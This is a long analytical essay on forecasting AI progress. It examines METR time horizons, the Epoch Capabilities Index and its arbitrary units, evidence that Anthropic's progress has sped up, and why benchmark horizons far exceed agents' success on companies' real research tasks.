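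Two older forecasts of human-level AI show the contrast between steady and accelerating growth. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers and got a century or more. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and got 2029. In 2026, Kurzweil's forecast looks much more plausible than Hanson's.

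Erdil makes a similar calculation. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a system as capable as a person, given a good enough learning algorithm. Developers passed that amount around 2023 but still lack the algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding it will take between the computing power already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit based on evolution, with each power of ten equally likely. If developers' total computing use grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives them about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% for caution, then argues that the real probability is significantly higher.

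The calculation shows why human-level AI by 2030 couldn't be dismissed, but the percentage comes from an assumed range. If the upper limit were 10³⁵, the same method could give 60%. As with Moravec's 3% for Kasparov's brain, nobody has measured the quantity that determines the result.

A forecast based on a well-understood cause can still get the date wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having found reasonably compelling arguments that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and larger training runs could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers did expand both, but GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the doubling time for the year had been about 135 days. The expansion had a smaller effect than expected, just as extra speed helped Deep Blue less than its designers had expected.

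Backtests outside AI suggest that adding a cause to a trendline often improves its forecasts only slightly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, which in theory lowers costs because manufacturers learn by making things. The forecasts based on production were only slightly better, and the two methods mostly erred in the same direction by similar amounts. This is expected when the cause grows exponentially. If production grows by a fixed percentage a year and cost falls as a power of production, cost also falls by a fixed percentage a year, so the two methods give the same forecast.

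Knowing the cause of a trend is most useful when that cause is about to change. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power alone determines the time horizon, and that a fivefold yearly increase in computing power has doubled the horizon every 207 days. If computing power began to only double each year, the horizon would double about every 480 days. The past horizons would be the same either way, so a forecaster would have to look at chip orders, power supplies and budgets to see the slowdown coming.

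Money is one limit on this growth, because developers can't keep increasing spending several-fold a year for many more years unless AI earns enough to pay for it. Within a fixed budget, they can still move computing power to a newer method, such as reinforcement learning. They could expand reinforcement learning much faster than total computing power while it used a small share of the total, but its growth has to slow once it uses a large share. That would produce a temporary burst of progress, and a line fitted during the burst would be too steep. METR's November doubling time shows no such slowdown yet.

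The supply of training data is harder to forecast. Researchers have repeatedly found new ways to produce data when existing sources ran short, but nobody knows how long they can continue. Data are easier to produce for tasks whose answers a program can check, because a model can attempt them many times and learn from the results. This helps explain why models have improved so quickly at coding and mathematics, and it is a reason not to apply the doubling times from those fields to work that is slow or difficult to judge.

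The choice between the steady and accelerating curves depends mostly on how much AI contributes to research. A one-time doubling of research speed would give a steeper exponential. The doubling time would keep shrinking only if each improvement in the models sped up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. Writing code faster is not enough if researchers then spend their time waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run. In METR's November tests, models did poorly at part of that work. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

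## One index from many benchmarks, and the problem of its units

METR estimates, from evidence other than time horizons, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This estimate led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecast forward. The main published evidence for it is an index that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic adapted this index from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI designed to track progress beyond the floor and ceiling of any single benchmark.

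### How the index joins easy and hard benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a steep slope makes a benchmark sensitive to small differences in capability, but only within a narrow range.

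Nobody knows any of these values beforehand. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing all the recorded scores. In a small invented example, two models take two tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | 88% | 73% |

In log-odds, 27% is −1, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. If the easy test sets the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, then A's capability is 1 and B's is 2. On the hard test, their log-odds are −1 and 1, so one unit of capability raises the log-odds by 2, and the slope is 2. The two scores are equally far from 50%, so the difficulty is halfway between the two capabilities, at 1.5.

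Suppose a newer model takes only the hard test and scores 88%. Its log-odds of 2 must equal 2(C − 1.5), so its capability C is 2.5. The formula predicts that it would score 92% on the easy test, and we can compare the model with older ones that never took the hard test.

That last step is possible only because A and B took both tests. The real data has little overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about 19%. It excludes models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Epoch AI applies the same minimum to its public index, which now uses 41 benchmarks.

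The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if you add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The paper fixed the scale with WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and because the scale is arbitrary, the 15% gap between those numbers doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

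A single number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The exceptions follow a pattern. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on a test involving images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image test. Two models with the same index value can therefore have different strengths.

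### A forecast for 2028

The best models had gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Extending the trend in a straight line gives a score of roughly 4.4 in October 2028, three more steps of that size.

Few people know what a capability of 4.4 would look like, so the researchers converted it to a time horizon. Using models that METR had also tested, they fitted

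horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives GPT-5 about three hours, between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214 minutes. For October 2028, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives somewhat less, about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous work or 48 weeks at 40 hours each. Small differences on the index become large ones here, since an extra 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by 45%.

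The forecast relies on two assumptions that go far beyond the data. It assumes that the index will keep rising at the same rate, and that the relation between index and horizon will hold for tasks hundreds of times longer than the few-hour horizons for which the researchers could check it. They backtested the first assumption by extending the trend from September 2024, and slightly underestimated the index over the following year. This was a hard test because they deliberately started it just as reasoning models arrived.

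### The speed-up in 2024

When the researchers allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. The index rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and by 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. In tests on simulated data, the method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also indicated a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. The researchers acknowledge that a bend found this way is a reason to look further.

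Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared their predictions for the next six months. On the first three measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the public index, Epoch estimates that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and others 6.

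WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The series also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too little to reveal a real change.

Three of the four measures sped up, but they overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. FrontierMath contributes to both the index and the mathematics score, and all three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. It also could not determine the shape of the growth, because several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines.

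### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the internal and public benchmarks, so values on the two indexes aren't comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and agents, and Epoch's to difficult mathematics.

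METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and could include unreleased models in their analysis. The table compares growth on Anthropic's index before and since October 2025, using figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
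| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

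The difference between a jump and a steeper line matters for forecasts because a jump may not repeat. *Over eight months of progress in two* had already observed that, with Mythos, Anthropic seemed to make half a year's normal progress in two months. After METR's report, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit well, though a jump alone did not. On that reading, the trend is faster than before but not twice as fast.

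The index was only part of METR's evidence, and outsiders can't judge the rest. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

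A figure like "twice as fast" can have practical consequences. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that the company crosses if AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Checking this requires measuring amounts of progress, so the index must be at least an interval scale.

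### Where the units come from

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the index is not a good scale for general capability. Its equal intervals come from the logistic curve in its formula, much as those of IQ come from the bell curve. The researchers chose the logistic curve because it is simple and conventional.

In the invented example, the choice of curve changes the relative sizes of the steps between models but not the models' order. On the hard test, models A, B and the newer model scored 27%, 73% and 88%. With the logistic curve, their capabilities are 1, 2 and 2.5, so the second step is half as large as the first. With a curve that rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the steps are proportional to 46 and 15 percentage points, so the second is only a third as large. We can't tell from the actual data which curve is right,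 because both fit about equally well. As Lewis points out, the Rosetta Stone paper tried a straight line of this kind, and it accounted for 86.8% of the variance, against 86.4% for the logistic curve.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because switching between reasonable curves changes the gaps between neighbouring models but not the general picture. A more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want tests that distinguish between the best current models, and Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

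In principle the formula corrects for this. The hard test in the example spread A and B twice as far apart as the easy test did, and its slope of 2 cancelled the difference. If the fitted slope had been 1, the hard test would have placed the models two units apart instead of one. The correction works only if all the benchmarks follow curves of the same shape and enough models have taken both old and new benchmarks.

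The content of the tests also changed. Many benchmarks added since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. An index with more of these tests can rise faster when reasoning models appear, even if other abilities improve at the old rate.

METR's time horizon could have a similar flaw, because its tasks also come from separate collections, and the longer ones probably separate models more sharply than the shortest. A single logistic curve fitted to all the tasks has to compromise between them, so extra successes can lower a model's estimated horizon. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about a quarter, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. If both measures exaggerate progress as models move from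 the older kind of task to the newer, their agreement about 2024 is not independent confirmation.

Lewis calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive". Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the ceiling, and the index may be correcting properly for the sharper tests. Lewis also didn't recalculate the index with only old or only new benchmarks, partly because a real speed-up could disappear in such a small set of data. Developers had also found a new way to train models, which is an independent reason to expect a speed-up in 2024. Giving reasoning more weight may even be right if the hardest useful work depends on it more.

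The explanation also fits 2024 better than the period since October 2025, because reasoning benchmarks had already been common for more than a year by then. Anthropic might have changed its internal benchmarks in that period, but outsiders can't check.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same progress

The index rises in a nearly straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially, but they show much the same progress on different scales. Epoch AI says that five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when it launched the index. If the index rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 on its revised tasks.

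The horizon also grows roughly exponentially with an ordinary test score. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, and because METR gives nearly every task to every model, a model's horizon depends almost entirely on how many tasks it completes. Lewis estimates that completing another 6% of the tasks doubles the horizon.

That relation is a finding about how long tasks take people. Lewis suggests it arises because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly might take someone else weeks with a textbook, but few would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, the exponential describes how people slow down on hard tasks, and AI ability itself could be rising at a steady rate.

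Treating minutes as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, one of 719. Measured in minutes, that gain of 426 would be more progress than AI had made in its whole history up to Opus 4.5. On Epoch's scale, at five points per doubling, the same gain is about six and a half points, or a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

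Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, and at 80% success the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But any steady exponential eventually leads to the same conclusion. If a horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months always add more minutes than all earlier time combined. This counts against reading the steep curve in minutes as a measure of how fast AI is getting more capable, but not against METR's measurements or against forecasts of the horizon itself.

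### What survives if only the order is right

In its FAQ, which Lewis criticises, Epoch AI agrees that an index value means nothing by itself. But it maintains that the scale is linear, so "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On this view, other measures, such as the time horizon, need not rise in proportion to the index, but a change in the index's slope does mean that progress has sped up or slowed down.

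Researchers could study how impressive a step is by asking people, and the little evidence available doesn't favour the index. The Rosetta Stone paper estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users felt that the earlier step was bigger. The researchers suggested that several good models released in between had made GPT-5 less surprising, and that they had too few scores for the older models. Both explanations are plausible, but the claim that equal steps on the index are equally impressive still has little support.

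Suppose we trust the index only to put models in the right order.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes |
| One developer reached another's level eight months later | Yes |
| Matching an older model takes less computing power each year | Yes |
| The best models improve at a steady rate | No |
| Progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 | No |
| Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before | No |

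The second and third claims still hold because they compare models at the same level and measure the difference in months or computing power, which have sound units of their own. The paper estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though this figure is very uncertain, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold one. The researchers used the index's units to calculate it, but one could measure the same quantity without those units by training models with old and new methods until they perform equally well.

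The last three claims fail because a change of scale can remove the speed-up. If each point above 137, roughly where the first reasoning models began, counted as only 6/14 of a point, the gain of 14 points a year would become 6 and the trend would be straight, while the models' ranking would stay the same.

But someone would need a reason to choose that scale, and in practice most people trust more than the order. Lewis accepts that we can often tell a large gap from a small one, and that capability is closer to linear in the index than in its 250th power. Such rough judgements may be enough to say that AI has improved much more since GPT-4 than between two minor updates, but they are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic's progress is 1.4 or 2 times as fast as before.

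The units also affect arguments about AI improving itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a higher index means more research labour, which raises the index again. Progress accelerates if each gain in index points brings the next gain of the same size sooner. The date on which AI can do all of a company's research doesn't depend on the index's units. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* recommends tracking such milestones directly and comparing samples of models' work side by side to show how much they have improved.

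### Can a person be placed on the index?

In the formula, m can be a person as well as a machine. A person who took at least four of the benchmarks could get a value the same way a model does, and General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* attempts to place human expertise on the scale.

Human scores usually come from different people on each benchmark. For example, GPQA tested scientists, who averaged about 70% on questions in their own fields, while METR timed engineers on software tasks. Combining their results would describe a team of specialists rather than any single person, though a team could still be a useful reference.

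A single person might not fit on the scale. Suppose a specialist scores 50% on both tests in the invented example, because the hard one covers a subject they know well. Their score implies a capability of 0 on the easy test and 1.5 on the hard one, and a compromise such as 0.75 would predict neither score well. Lewis expects people to fit poorly in general, because one number can summarise AI models only to the extent that they resemble one another, and people have a different mix of strengths from AI models.

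The time horizon provides an indirect way to place people on the index. Lewis puts the 50% horizon of METR's human experts at about 1.5 hours, and the paper's formula converts 90 minutes to a capability score of 2.46, almost exactly that of o4-mini, released in April 2025. But the researchers fitted the formula to AI models, so applying it to people assumes that a person with a given horizon has the same other abilities as a model with that horizon. The score reflects the experts' success rate on METR's tasks, and can't be used to date when AI matched people in general.

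## From test scores to real work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to using graphs to forecast when superhuman AI will arrive. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that extending a long-steady line by another year or two often works, but argue that nobody knows what abilities a model will have at a given level on the line. Researchers can project a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but they have to run a model with that perplexity to find out how well it plays chess.

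The complaint is strongest for perplexity, because nobody wants low perplexity for its own sake. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, since most people have some idea of what an eight-hour task involves. Still, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google released data on tasks their employees give to AI agents, so for those two companies we can compare the trendline's values with results on everyday work.

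### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

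OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same main title, explains the method the company used then. An AI agent classified each task in the sessions as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company estimated how long each task would take a person, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. The November figures use an updated version of this method.

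METR's formula can convert these percentages into time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 at the first length and −0.62 at the second, a drop of 0.46 per doubling. A 50% chance of success means log-odds of zero, which is 0.35 doublings (0.16/0.46) below 2.8 hours, so the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours. An 80% chance means log-odds of 1.39, which requires halving the task length about three more times, to about 16 minutes.

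| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The two doubling times come from the same four percentages, and the 80% figure is much less reliable because it describes tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. The horizon would have been longer despite the worse result because the fitted curve would have been steeper and so reached 80% at a longer task.

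OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. A team that delegated equal numbers of each would see a success rate of 52%. If it switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. The rate can also fall while agents improve, if researchers give better models harder tasks. In September, OpenAI saw its researchers delegating higher-level and longer work.

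In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a horizon of 2.2 hours because the intern works under human direction. During the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. The November percentages count only tasks that agents finished alone.

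### A gap of 33 times

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the company data with the benchmarks by converting models' values on Epoch's capabilities index to METR time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's, which come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario were higher, at 111 and 114.

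The essay's second comparison uses the leading benchmark horizon on 1 September, which Naam puts at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's real-task horizon and 177 times Google's, so those horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's two bands imply a similar horizon of 16 minutes. The ratio is four times as large as in the first comparison because the second uses the best model available instead of the models the companies were using.

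Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they made their graphs. He suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the same model, is consistent with this account. It found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that the work as a whole had not sped up significantly.

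One of the three objections from critics that Naam lists in an addendum is that Epoch's index may not convert well to time horizons. The conversion could well be off by a factor of two or three. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and at five index points per doubling, the conversion would have to be off by 25 points to explain it. That is more than the whole distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. METR's direct measurements also point to a large gap. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as in METR's original data, then GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, or 33 to 50 times the 12 minutes.

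Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could matter for the factor of 133, which may compare one company's best model with office work done by another company's models. It doesn't affect the factor of 33, because the benchmark estimate and the real-task results behind it are for the same models.

Anthropic's own figures don't show whether its gap is smaller. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise, which is easier than finishing alone. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

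### Impossible tasks and a different clock

The remaining objection is that some of the assigned tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of a bug that left no trace. METR repairs or removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but nobody checks a colleague's request this way.

Suppose a share u of the tasks is impossible. Agents' success rate on the possible tasks is then the measured rate divided by 1 − u. Applying this correction to both of OpenAI's October percentages gives the following horizons.

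| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 min |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 min |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 min |
| 40% | 7.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 2.7 times as long and the factor of 33 would shrink to about 12. If 40% were impossible, a factor of nearly 4 would still remain. So the objection is a good one, but an implausibly large share of the tasks would have to be impossible to explain the whole factor of 33.

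METR and OpenAI may be counting different people's time, which could explain more of the gap. METR timed outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers in a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code, a task estimated at two hours might take outsiders ten hours or more. If a fifth of the tasks are also impossible, even a fivefold difference in time would reduce the gap from 33 to about 2.5.

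Whichever explanation is right, someone who reads "a working week" off METR's graph and expects an agent to do what an experienced employee does in a week will be disappointed, so we can't conclude that the graph is fine and Naam is mistaken. But the explanations matter for forecasts, because a difference in clocks might stay the same for years, while other causes might change.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

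An agent's work can also pass a benchmark without meeting an employer's standards. In March 2026, METR reported a study in which maintainers of software projects reviewed AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers rejected about half, for reasons such as poor code quality or ignoring the project's conventions.

If maintainers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent that passes every test still succeeds only 50% of the time. It therefore has no 80% time horizon, however long its benchmark horizon gets. To reach 80%, it would have to write code that maintainers accept more often, and longer benchmark horizons alone don't guarantee that.

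There are reasons not to take the 50% too literally. Maintainers also reject some human contributions, so the fair comparison is between the two rejection rates. Human contributors can also usually revise their code after a review, and an agent that fixed its code after one comment would still save the maintainer a lot of work. Still, a forecaster who extends a line of SWE-bench scores is predicting how often code will pass tests, not how often a project will use it.

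### Tasks that need judgement

Software has automatic tests, but METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included work with no such check. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

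In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) probably used the same test to evaluate Opus 5.5, and describes the test as a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. If the ratings come from people, a model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them. The models' current shortfall probably has a simpler explanation, but the test may not be able to show a model overtaking people.

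The evaluation-design results suggest improvement over the year, but they are of little use for forecasting. The ratings are ordinal and don't measure how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above", or how much further "useful" is. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the new model could fully automate AI research and development.

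Staff at OpenAI gave a similar account. According to The Rundown AI, those interviewed complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. These are anecdotes, and they concern the ability for which there is the least other evidence.

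### Does AI make people faster?

Employers who don't plan to let agents work unsupervised may care less about horizons than about how much AI speeds up their staff. To test this, METR ran a trial in 2025 that randomly selected which tasks experienced open-source developers would do with AI and which they would do without it. Developers were 19% slower when they used early-2025 models, according to ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app's *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

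This result is the opposite of what someone would expect if they took the time horizon as a measure of usefulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. But the developers knew their projects well, and by the same comparison of contractors and maintainers, a task that takes an outsider an hour takes an insider 3 to 12 minutes. If a model reliably saves someone only a few minutes of work, explaining the task and checking the result can easily take longer than that.

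A year later the result had changed direction. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers up, but that its trial no longer gives a reliable estimate of how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed them up. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, the trial finds no speed-up. METR therefore thinks the true effect was probably larger than the effect in its raw data.

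A trial that compares the time per task can also show a slowdown when developers are getting more done, because many of them now run several agents at once. For example, four tasks that would each take an hour by hand might all be finished after two hours with four agents running side by side. Each task has then taken twice as long, but the developer has done four hours' work in two.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone the same task, so nobody could choose a favourable one. Participants were randomly assigned an AI model and had to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with a single task, and running time is easy to measure, so we can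 infer little from the result about work that needs judgement.

OpenAI instead surveyed 101 of its staff. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. For that to be a good trade, each remaining person would have to get at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much done with agents as without. But the question was hypothetical, and METR's trial had already shown that people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them.

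A large speed-up on some tasks also doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If agents take over 60 hours of a 100-hour project and finish their part almost instantly, the project still takes about 40 hours, which is 2.5 times as fast. Making the agents even faster would save almost no time. OpenAI makes the same point about its own research, where it expects people to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

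### A constant lag or slower growth

We can extend the gap between benchmarks and real work into the future in two ways. The first assumes that real work is harder by a constant factor, so its time horizon grows as fast as METR's. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would delay progress on real work by 18 months, and a factor of 41 by 19 months. The large ratio in Naam's comparison would then change the predicted dates only modestly.

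On the second, the real-work horizon doubles more slowly, every R months instead of METR's D, so the gap keeps growing. After t months, a gap of g times has become

g × 2^(t/D − t/R)

The next table starts in October 2026 from a gap of 33 and a real-work horizon of 12 minutes. It uses METR's doubling time and the two calculated from OpenAI's success rates.

| Real-work horizon doubles every | Gap in October 2027 | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success |
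|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (as on METR's tasks) | 33 times | May 2028 |
| 5 months (OpenAI, 50% success) | 63 times | Around the end of 2028 |
| 19 months (OpenAI, 80% success) | About 215 times | Early 2035 |

Naam favours the second reading and points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. The 50% figures support this reading much less strongly. A doubling every five months is still faster than METR's original trend of one every seven, and seven months of data with a changing mix of tasks aren't enough to distinguish it from one every 3.6 months. Choosing between 50% and 80% moves the last date in the table by more than six years, and of the two, the 80% figure could be overturned by a change of three percentage points in a single result.

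The case for a constant lag rests mainly on METR's earlier work, in which agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidy ones. The advantage of insiders over outsiders also has no obvious reason to grow. Epoch AI's evidence supports slower growth, because the speed-up it found was mostly in subjects where a program can check the answers. Training on such answers does less for code that has to satisfy a maintainer or a research plan that takes months to test. Both could be true, because well-defined tasks inside a company may follow METR's trendline with a constant delay while those that depend on judgement fall further behind.

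OpenAI could do much to distinguish the two readings with data it already has. If it tested the models it was using in March on a sample of October's tasks, the change in success would reflect the models alone. If people who know the code attempted the same sample, OpenAI would learn how long the tasks really take and how many are impossible. Results for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would also let it measure the 80% horizon directly.

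Another year might not be enough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of five months. By October 2027, the first would bring the real-work horizon to two hours and the second to about one hour. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve, and that much uncertainty could obscure the difference. Another year should be enough to confirm or rule out the 19 months.

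Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan lean towards the second reading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor told reporters it was no surprise that models did badly on METR's open-ended tests, and he welcomed the tests.

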